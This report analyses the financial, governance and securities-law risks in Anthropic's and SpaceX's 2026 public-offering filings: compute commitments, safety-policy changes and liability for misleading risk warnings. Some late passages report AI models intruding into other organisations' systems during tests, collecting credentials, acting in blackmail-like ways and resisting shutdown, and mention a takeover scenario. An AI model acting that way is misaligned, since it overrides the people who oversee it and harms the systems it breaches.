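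The Cox ruling quickly affected lawsuits against X and Anthropic, neither of which had taken part in that case. On 1 April a court paused a lawsuit by music publishers against X so that X could seek a dismissal based on the ruling. On 20 April Concord Music Group (2026) and other publishers dropped their claims that Anthropic was responsible for other people's infringement, probably because of the ruling. They kept their claim that Anthropic itself had copied the songs.

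A ruling against one developer can hurt the others in the same way. District judges do not have to follow each other's rulings, so Alsup and Chhabria could disagree within two days. An appeals court's rulings bind every federal trial court in its region, and the Supreme Court's bind courts nationwide. If the Ninth Circuit decided that training on protected books was not fair use, the ruling would affect the cases against both Anthropic and Meta in California. Judges in New York, where the main cases against OpenAI are, would not have to follow it but would probably consider it carefully.

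Owning several developers protects an investor less if the lawsuits against them depend on the same legal question. Suppose four developers each have a 25% chance of losing $10 billion. The chance that all four lose is about 0.4% if the cases are independent and 25% if the same legal question decides them all. The expected loss is $10 billion either way, but an investor who owns all four is 64 times as likely to suffer the full $40 billion loss when the cases share a legal question.

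Settlements do not bind other courts, but they affect what later plaintiffs expect. Meta is also accused of downloading books from Library Genesis, one of the pirate libraries in the Anthropic case, and its lawyers now have to negotiate with plaintiffs who know that Anthropic paid $3,000 per work. A Supreme Court ruling against one developer on fair use could make losses probable for several others at once. Those that could estimate the cost would have to record it in the same quarter, even if their own cases had not reached trial.

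## Compute commitments, dependence on partners and safety commitments

Anthropic reported purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November 2026, and $900.9 billion on 10 November. Either figure is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In the year to September 2027, the company must pay about $1.5 billion, the cost of its copyright settlement, every eight days under contracts it has already signed, mostly for computing power.

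EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the first 12 months and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

The total is less exact than it looks. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the earlier figure relates to deals that can be terminated or that depend on a condition, such as a supplier raising the money to build. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

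### How a temporary halt in sales can ruin a company

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

A company whose costs stay the same when its sales change has high operating leverage, which magnifies the effect of rising or falling sales on profit. Anthropic has mostly benefited from this. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later these costs were 55% of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity the company had ordered in advance.

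In a hypothetical example of the bad kind, a developer receives $6 billion a month from customers and spends $5.5 billion a month, $5 billion of it on compute. It has $20 billion in cash. A government orders it to stop selling for three months, and a fifth of its customers never return.

| | Developer must pay for all the compute it ordered | Developer pays only for the compute it uses |
|---|---|---|
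| Monthly profit before the halt | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Spending during the halt | $16.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cash when sales resume | $3.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Monthly result afterwards | Loss of $0.7 billion | Profit of $0.3 billion |

With fixed commitments, the developer survives the halt but runs out of cash five months after the government lets it sell again. It could try to borrow, sell shares or rent out its spare processors. Renting would work well if only one company had to stop selling, but badly if the order covered every frontier developer, since they would all have processors to spare.

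Conventional software companies also have high operating leverage, because an extra customer costs them little. But their largest cost is usually staff, which they can cut within months.

Anthropic has a much larger cushion than the company in the example. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reports, and its share sales in November brought in more than $100 billion. With roughly $250 billion available, it could easily survive another withdrawal like the 19-day one in June.

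Anthropic might even get to 2031 without any growth. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, the company would receive about $288 billion, which is $163 billion less than its commitments for the period. Paying the difference from its cushion would leave about $87 billion for salaries and everything else, or $5 billion a quarter. Judging by its accounts, it spent about $4 billion a quarter on these in the first half of 2026. This thin margin would disappear if most of the $150 billion to $175 billion in commitments outside the total also fell due in the same period.

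WeWork shows the risk of this kind of business. It leased office buildings for many years and rented out desks for much shorter periods. Its 2019 prospectus listed about $47 billion of future lease payments, equal to 15 years of revenue at its rate at the time. WeWork cancelled that offering and listed two years later by another route. The pandemic emptied its offices while it still owed rent, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. However, WeWork was losing almost as much money as it took in, whereas Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and its operations were close to breaking even.

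### The cost of ordering too little

Anthropic could have avoided some of this risk by ordering less compute, but when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, it rents processors at short notice for a much higher price. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion this way and had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

Short-term compute was only one cause of Anthropic's operating loss. The company also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Long-term compute would also have cost money, so only the difference in price counts as extra expense. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, a figure invented for illustration, the extra expense was about $1.7 billion, which would also have been enough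 to turn a profit into a loss.

The share of revenue left after computing costs fell from 52% to 42% in the quarter, according to AdValorem. Small changes in margins can matter a lot to shareholders. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if its gross margin dropped below 35%, although PitchBook may define the margin differently.

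In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a developer must order computing capacity years before it knows what customers will want. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects revenue to turn out higher about nine times in ten, EconoTimes reports. How cautious that plan is depends on the accuracy of the company's forecast, and nobody has much experience forecasting a business that grows this quickly.

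Ordering enough processors doesn't guarantee that they will arrive. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella interviews Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, who distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a grid connection. If a data centre opens late, Anthropic must turn customers away or rent more short-term capacity, which is expensive.

### Partners that are also competitors

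Few companies can supply computing power on this scale, and several of them sell their own AI models. In early 2026, OpenAI told its investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and that OpenAI's business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Microsoft had invested $13 billion for a 27% stake, and it sells its own assistant, Copilot. Rolfes adds that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue.

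An OpenAI spokesperson called the warning a standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years. Even if that is true, the warning can still inform investors. It describes a smaller risk than it once did, because OpenAI had few alternatives to Microsoft in its early years and has since signed up other suppliers.

Anthropic spreads its orders among more partners. Dina gives these amounts from a September draft of its prospectus:

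| Partner | Anthropic's commitment | Partner's other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Lends to Anthropic |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Owns shares in Anthropic and sells the Gemini models |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Owns shares in Anthropic and sells its own models |
| SpaceX (through xAI) | Up to $84.5 billion, mostly cancellable | Sells the Grok models |
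| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and sells Copilot |

Anthropic's spending commitment to Google had risen to $121.3 billion by November, according to Rijo. If it spends less than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

SpaceX is the partner that can most easily end its agreements with Anthropic. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery under two agreements. Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity by the end of May 2027, before the data centres meant to replace it are ready. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in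 *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue by leaving the contract. Anthropic's payments, at $3.1 billion a month, would equal almost two-thirds of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX could try to rent the processors to somebody else, but few customers need that many. If an investor buys shares in both companies to spread the risk of frontier AI, both holdings still depend partly on this contract.

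Some partners also supply the money Anthropic spends with them. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years, according to InterCapital. Rolfes describes such deals as suppliers "financing their customer". Broadcom's arrangement is more like a loan. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes cover Anthropic's rent for chips and that the 9% interest compounds rather than being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

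Anthropic may lose part of its partners' financial support when it most needs it. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so a halt in sales could deprive Anthropic of both its income and that funding. Amazon has offered a credit facility, but it expires 30 months after the listing, or in May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's commitments continue until 2045.

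A supplier that owns shares in its customer also has a reason to be lenient. Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12%. At the offering price, a 12% stake would be worth $180 billion, more than Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Amazon would lose more by driving Anthropic into bankruptcy than by renegotiating the contract. But the two companies' interests sometimes differ, as Amazon's report to the White House about Fable showed in June.

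Investors cannot easily check these relationships against the partners' own filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that each side named the other in only four. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai.

### Safety frameworks as limits on sales

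A developer that owes billions for compute needs to sell its newest model quickly, but its own safety framework may prevent that. If the model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, or tests cannot rule out that it has, the developer cannot release it until certain safeguards are in place.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give real help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, so it added stricter security and filters. The safeguards were ready in time, and its safety framework caused no long delay. By contrast, the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra contributed to a costly pause in August 2026. Rolfes advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow Anthropic's releases or limit how it can make money from its best models.

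According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that concerns its own research. Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. The version from a week earlier did not include the warning. Reaching the threshold could bring additional safety requirements.

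The threshold is unusual because reaching it would also be a commercial success. Unlike a threshold for biological weapons, which covers an ability that almost no honest customer would pay for, this one covers progress in using models to build better models, which Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's core plan. Shareholders should therefore expect the company to reach it if the business is going well. The cost to them depends on what the policy then requires the company to do.

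### The February 2026 policy change

In the first version of its safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It dropped the promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and commits the company to regular public risk reports.

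Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the change in Time magazine, arguing that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. If the most careful developer drops out, the others will decide how fast the technology advances, and the careful developer can no longer test its safety methods on the most capable models. Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when keeping it is expensive, and that every developer can use Kaplan's argument as an excuse. If they all do, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer to.

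OpenAI's 2025 framework already included a similar exception, which allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI still paused by itself in 2026, which shows that a company may do more than it has promised. But it may also do less, and shareholders have no contract to enforce.

The change benefits shareholders who mainly fear a halt in sales and hurts those who mainly fear a disaster. On the earlier figures, a three-month delay to a new model that would raise revenue by 10% costs a developer of Anthropic's size roughly $1.7 billion. One such delay every year, with the cost growing in line with the business, would reduce the company's value by about $34 billion, compared with about $29 billion for an extra 0.1% yearly chance of ruin. A binding promise to pause would therefore make up for the value lost to delays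 if it lowered the yearly chance of ruin by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, which helps explain why reasonable people disagree about the policy.

Regulation may also discourage developers from making firm promises. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a vague commitment is legally safer than a specific one. Anthropic now says it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, according to Mowshowitz, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other developers to do the same. The subscribers in the September antitrust suit object to competitors agreeing to slow down.

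### Who can put the mission before profit

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have great freedom in how they balance profit against the public mission. A court will generally accept such a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot. At a listed company, shareholders need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that is about 24,000 shares at the offering price. The legal form allows a board to sacrifice profit for safety but rarely requires it to. A company can also give up its benefit status, as xAI, then a Nevada benefit corporation, did in 2024.

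Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's board, so it could in principle appoint directors who would delay a profitable model. But the co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters, and Mowshowitz reports that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust gains power only when enough founders leave. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a competent governance body rather than one focused on AI safety.

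So far, Anthropic's structure has mainly protected its founders' freedom to decide. They turned down the Pentagon's terms, at considerable cost to shareholders, and they dropped the promise to pause, which reduced the cost of safety. Outside shareholders could not have prevented either decision, and there is no public sign that the Trust forced one or tried to stop the other. Those who trust the founders may like this arrangement, since it also keeps short-term shareholders from pushing for a reckless release, but it gives investors little protection from the founders' mistakes.

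OpenAI gives control to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX (owner of xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to a public mission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the board | The Trust can elect a majority, but founders and employees can overrule it | The Foundation appoints all directors | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes |
| Financial stake of the body guarding the mission | None | 26% of the shares | No such body |

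The Foundation has more money for charity when OpenAI's shares rise, so unlike Anthropic's Trust, it has a financial reason to favour growth. But OpenAI's safety rules are stricter on paper. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop a release. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The two attorneys general therefore have a say in whether OpenAI keeps the agreement, while no official has a similar role under Anthropic's Trust.

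A dispute at OpenAI also tested such powers in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the dispute put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. At Anthropic, employees who disagreed with the Trust might not need to threaten to resign, because they could join the founders and outvote it.

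## When a risk warning is itself misleading

Outside shareholders in SpaceX and Anthropic cannot outvote management, but they can sue if the company misled them when they bought their shares. A risk warning can itself be misleading. For example, a company that warns its systems "could" leak data when it knows they already have may give investors a false idea of the risk.

### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

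Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 usually gives buyers in a public offering their strongest claim. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets them sue if the registration statement, when it became effective, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one that was required or was needed to keep the statement from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Directors, underwriters and the officers who signed are liable too, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

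The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, as Anthropic announced that day. A court would judge the statement by the facts on that date, so an undisclosed incident on 17 November could support a claim but one on 19 November could not.

Rule 10b-5 covers many more statements, including annual reports, press releases and interviews, but its claims are harder to prove:

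| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities |
| Company's state of mind | Irrelevant | Intent or recklessness |
| Who can sue | People whose shares came from that registration | People who bought or sold shares and lost money because of the deception |
| Final deadline | Three years after the offering | Five years after the violation |

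CrowdStrike's shareholders lost their Rule 10b-5 suit over the 2024 outage mainly because they had not adequately alleged intent or recklessness. CrowdStrike could not have used that defence against a Section 11 claim.

Damages under Section 11 depend on the offering price. Suppose Anthropic's shares fall to $50 because of something it should have disclosed. A buyer could claim $33 a share whether they paid $83 in the offering or $97 on the first day of trading, because damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. If all 1.127 billion shares in the offering qualified, Anthropic would owe about $37 billion. It would owe nothing for any part of the fall that it could prove had another cause, such as a general drop in technology shares.

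Congress created a safe harbour in 1995 for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. It generally protects a company if the forecast came with meaningful warnings, or if plaintiffs cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. But the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits this protection to companies that already report to the SEC when they make the statement. The law also excludes initial public offerings, and Rose explains in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies going public therefore do not publish projections.

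Anthropic could not use the safe harbour for its prospectus but should be able to use it for its first annual report. Courts may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany it. Neither protection covers a false statement about something that has already happened.

### Warning about a risk that has already happened

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors that such problems could occur. In its next two quarterly reports, it reported no material changes to its risk factors. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October.

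In 2021, the Ninth Circuit held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if the risk has already come about, and it let shareholders proceed with their suit against Alphabet. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

Facebook, now Meta, made a similar mistake, but its case raises the harder question of whether a warning is misleading when the event it describes has happened but has not yet harmed the business. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could damage its business, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019. When shareholders sued, it argued that it had warned only of harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2023 because the misuse itself had occurred. The Supreme Court took Facebook's appeal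 but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

Other courts have taken different positions. In a 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum Brands, the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Ohio, reasoned that investors do not read risk factors as descriptions of the present. The Fifth Circuit, which covers SpaceX's home state of Texas, wrote in 1981 that it was "deceit" to call an event merely possible after it had occurred.

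The law firm Gibson Dunn, which defends companies in such cases, takes their side. Its *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* (2026) recommends opening the risk section with a notice that the section contains opinions about the future and that any past events it mentions are only examples. Risk factors are supposed to look ahead, and a large company that listed every past cyberattack would make the important ones hard to find. But most people who read that something "could" happen will assume it hasn't, and a general notice is unlikely to change that.

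Shareholders may have to enforce the rule against describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical after it had suffered two. But White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* reports that the current SEC has signalled it may be less likely to bring such cases.

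### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks for a heavy fuel oil that an international rule was about to restrict. It did not discuss the rule with investors. In February 2018 it announced that demand for storage had fallen, and its shares dropped about 41%.

In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5 prohibits half-truths but not pure silence, even if SEC rules required the company to discuss the subject. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who says nothing about having eaten a whole cake and one who admits only to having had dessert. Section 11 is stricter because it expressly covers the omission of facts that a company was required to state. A developer that left a dangerous test result out of its annual report might therefore have a defence that it would not have if it had omitted the result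 from its prospectus.

In *Sodha v. Golubowski*, decided on 29 August 2025, the Ninth Circuit clarified how much a company must add once it has started discussing a subject. The case concerned the 2021 public offering of Robinhood, a share-trading app. The court held that a company that publishes past results may also have to disclose results from an unfinished quarter if they are materially different. It rejected a lower court's test, under which only an "extreme departure" mattered. Robinhood asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to review the decision.

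The ruling is relevant to a complaint about Anthropic's first public prospectus, which did not include third-quarter results. According to Mowshowitz, some people accused Anthropic of hiding them, but he thought 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts to the required standard. Anthropic added the results on 2 November, before the registration statement took effect, which largely answers the complaint. *Sodha* could still matter if business had changed sharply in the first seven weeks of the fourth quarter, up to 18 November.

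In the other case, Walmart's shareholders complained that the company had described some investigations in detail but said less about the most threatening one. The Third Circuit held that unequal detail is not in itself fraud under Rule 10b-5. Anthropic could cite that ruling if shareholders complained only that it wrote less about extinction than about its computing contracts.

### Opinions and vague praise

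Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it was formed. For example, investors would assume that a company saying it believes it obeys the law had checked, and they would be misled if it had consulted no lawyer or ignored legal advice.

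Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023 over what it had told the public about its security, after Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update of its software. In July 2024 the judge found that press releases and podcasts praising the company's commitment to security were puffery, and dismissed the claims about them. He allowed a claim about a page on its website that described strong password rules and access controls, because internal documents suggested that the company did not follow them. He also found that the company's risk factors were stark and specific enough to warn investors. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

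Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to shareholders, quoted by Ortutay. A court would almost certainly consider that puffery, but would be more likely to hold Anthropic to a statement that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons before release, because investors could check that claim.

### Hard case: a model has already acted outside its controls

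Anthropic warns that its AI could "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026). Four of its models had already entered other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed those intrusions in the same prospectus, so its position is much stronger than Alphabet's. Shareholders might still argue that the disclosure and the warning were too far apart in the 335-page document for an ordinary reader to connect them, but courts generally read a prospectus as a whole.

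Suppose another developer had the same four intrusions and told investors only that its models "could" act outside its controls. In the Ninth Circuit, investors who bought its securities would probably have a good claim if the intrusions were material. The developer might answer that staff had set up the tests badly and that its warning was about a different risk, a model escaping to pursue its own aims.

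Whether a warning is misleading could depend on its wording. A badly configured test can lead a model to act "outside our intended controls" without pursuing its own aims. Warnings worded broadly to cover every possibility are therefore more likely to describe something that has already happened. SpaceX dealt with this problem in its warning about losing access to some markets by adding that this had happened before.

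Calling the warning an opinion would not help the developer much if the developer left out facts it knew. *Omnicare* also applies to reassuring statements about an incident. Anthropic, for example, said it had found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors would expect it to have searched thoroughly. If a company had checked only a few logs, the same statement could be literally true and still mislead them.

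A developer that said nothing about the risk would have a defence to a Rule 10b-5 claim under *Macquarie*. If the omission were in a prospectus, buyers could reply that Item 105 required the company to disclose the risk.

### Hard case: senior staff are more alarmed than the prospectus

Some of Anthropic's senior staff have publicly put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, but the company's prospectus gave no such number. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, Ortutay reports.

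Buyers could argue under *Omnicare* that when a company calls an outcome merely possible, it implies that its management does not consider the outcome likely. Amodei's view would matter most because, as chief executive, he must sign the registration statement. An employee's estimate is easier to dismiss as one person's opinion, though it would carry more weight if that employee led the relevant research.

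Anthropic has a strong answer because the estimates were public and so part of the total mix of information available to investors. Nolan also reports that Anthropic acknowledged the concern about existential risk within its own organisation. Section 11 bars a claim by anyone who knew the omitted fact when buying. To use this defence, though, Anthropic would have to prove what each investor knew, and it could not claim that every small investor had read Amodei's interviews.

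An undisclosed estimate of catastrophic risk would expose the company to far more legal risk than a public one. If directors had received an internal paper putting the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 5%, a prospectus that said only that one "could" occur might omit the kind of fact that *Omnicare* requires companies to disclose.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company can state opinions that are hard to challenge as misleading. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected, and explains why. It also lists weaknesses in its analysis, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Because investors can see how Anthropic reached its opinion, an error would not by itself make that opinion misleading, but leaving out contrary test results would.

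White & Case advises companies to keep their public statements consistent, partly because the SEC may compare their filings with what they say elsewhere. A company could do this by stopping its researchers from speaking publicly, but investors would then know less about the risk.

### Hard case: a company withdraws a safety promise

A company can break a promise without having lied. To show fraud, investors would need evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it repeated the promise after deciding to drop it.

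Anthropic ended its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, about nine months before its public offering, so anyone who bought shares in the offering could have known. Investors in earlier private rounds could sue only under the fraud rules, and the policy's wording would also make their case harder. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the original policy implied a pause without stating one, and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. The newsletter also reports that employees had told a critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Such comments might show how people understood the promise, but a court would probably give more weight to the written exception.

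Timing could make the claim much stronger. Suppose a listed developer's board decides in January to abandon a promise to pause, but the company repeats the promise in its annual report in March and announces the change in June. An investor who bought shares in April could argue that the company had lied about its current intentions. The safe harbour would probably not protect the company, because the directors knew in March that it would not keep the promise. If the company had left the policy out of its annual report, it could rely on *Macquarie*, as long as nothing else in the report implied that the promise still stood.

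The company might argue that the promise is puffery. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which its chief executive had allegedly violated, because such codes are aspirational. That argument would work for a pledge to "put safety first" but would be much weaker for a promise to stop training when a model reaches a specified threshold.

Securities law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their safety promises vague, as California's fines for breaking a safety framework already do.

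### Exaggerated claims about AI and about safety

Regulators call exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI "AI washing". In April 2025 the SEC charged the former head of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when people were processing them by hand. Shareholders also sued GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture sellers, over statements in its offering documents that it used AI in logistics. A New York judge let Section 11 claims go ahead in January 2025.

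Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Gibson Dunn notes that the agency's recent cases have focused on companies that lied about the technology they used.

The same antifraud laws apply to claims about safety. In November 2018, after the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. An internal review had already identified a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the findings. Shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, sued over its safety claims after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and Massey's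 new owner settled it for $265 million.

No comparable case seems to exist against a frontier developer. Nate's investors could check whether a person or a program had completed a purchase, but experts have no agreed test for whether an AI model is safe. Investors would also have to show that the claim mattered to them. The State of AI argues that talking about danger has helped Anthropic stand out and recruit staff. If so, investors could plausibly say that a false claim about its safety work affected what they paid for their shares.

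California's SB 53 addresses misleading risk statements more directly. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from misstating whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The state can enforce it even against a private company such as OpenAI, without showing that an investor lost money.

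### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, organised the statement. The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

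The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also object to its February decision to drop the promise to pause.

Anthropic had already answered this kind of criticism in the prospectus. Its founders wrote that they had started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and presented the public offering as a step towards reducing those dangers. Jared Kaplan had already defended dropping the promise to pause, arguing that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped alone.

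The criticism does not by itself show that Anthropic misled investors. The company disclosed its plan to use models to build better ones and its fear of where that might lead. Securities law allows a company to pursue a plan that it describes as dangerous. "Safe" is also too vague to support most fraud claims. The signers could have a legal argument if they found a specific false statement, such as a claim that Anthropic had performed a test when it had not.

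### Lawsuits so far

By early December 2026, no shareholder seems to have sued SpaceX or Anthropic over how the company described the risks of its AI models. Alphabet and Meta have faced suits over their risk factors, but those cases concerned users' data. Apple's shareholders sued in June 2025 over how soon new AI features for Siri would be ready, a dispute about what the product could do rather than the harm it might cause.

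The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of the quality of the disclosures. Shareholders usually sue after a sharp fall in price, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks. Buyers generally cannot recover anything under Section 11 while the shares are worth more than the offering price. They must also sue within a year of when they discovered the problem, or should have, and no later than November 2029. An AI disaster in 2031 would therefore come too late for a Section 11 claim over the 2026 prospectus.

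## How much the filings reveal and what should be required

Companies that fear lawsuits over omissions write long warnings, so readers can easily mistake a long risk section for a frank one. Mills compares the 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section with 50,400 in the 2026 IPO filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, and 15,600 in Meta's 2012 filing. At 240 words a minute, Anthropic's would take nearly five hours to read.

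The length of a company's disclosure is a poor guide to how dangerous its business is. Quantinuum used 72% as many words as Anthropic, although quantum computers aren't expected to threaten humanity. John Campbell and other accounting researchers found in 2014 that companies facing more risk do disclose more risk factors, but repetition can also raise the word count. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, found many repeated passages and thinks most of the text in such filings is boilerplate.

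Specific detail is a better test of how much a filing reveals. In 2016 Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how much of each company's risk section consisted of names, dates, places and amounts. When the section was more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to it and analysts were better able to judge the company's risk.

### The same risk in different filings

Anthropic and SpaceX both face the risk that their own models will harm outsiders, and both had already seen it happen when they filed.

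Anthropic described its models' intrusions during cybersecurity tests in some detail. Mills reports that it mentioned that one model had found a password and collected further credentials. Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

SpaceX gave fewer details about what its model had done but more about who was investigating. Its *S-1/A* mentions "allegations" that people used its AI products to create sexual images without consent, including images of children. That passage does not say how many images Grok made or when, but the filing names the two Grok modes that increase the risk. It also mentions an inquiry into Grok's use of personal data, which the Irish Data Protection Commission opened in February 2026, and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how chatbot companies protect children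 and teenagers.

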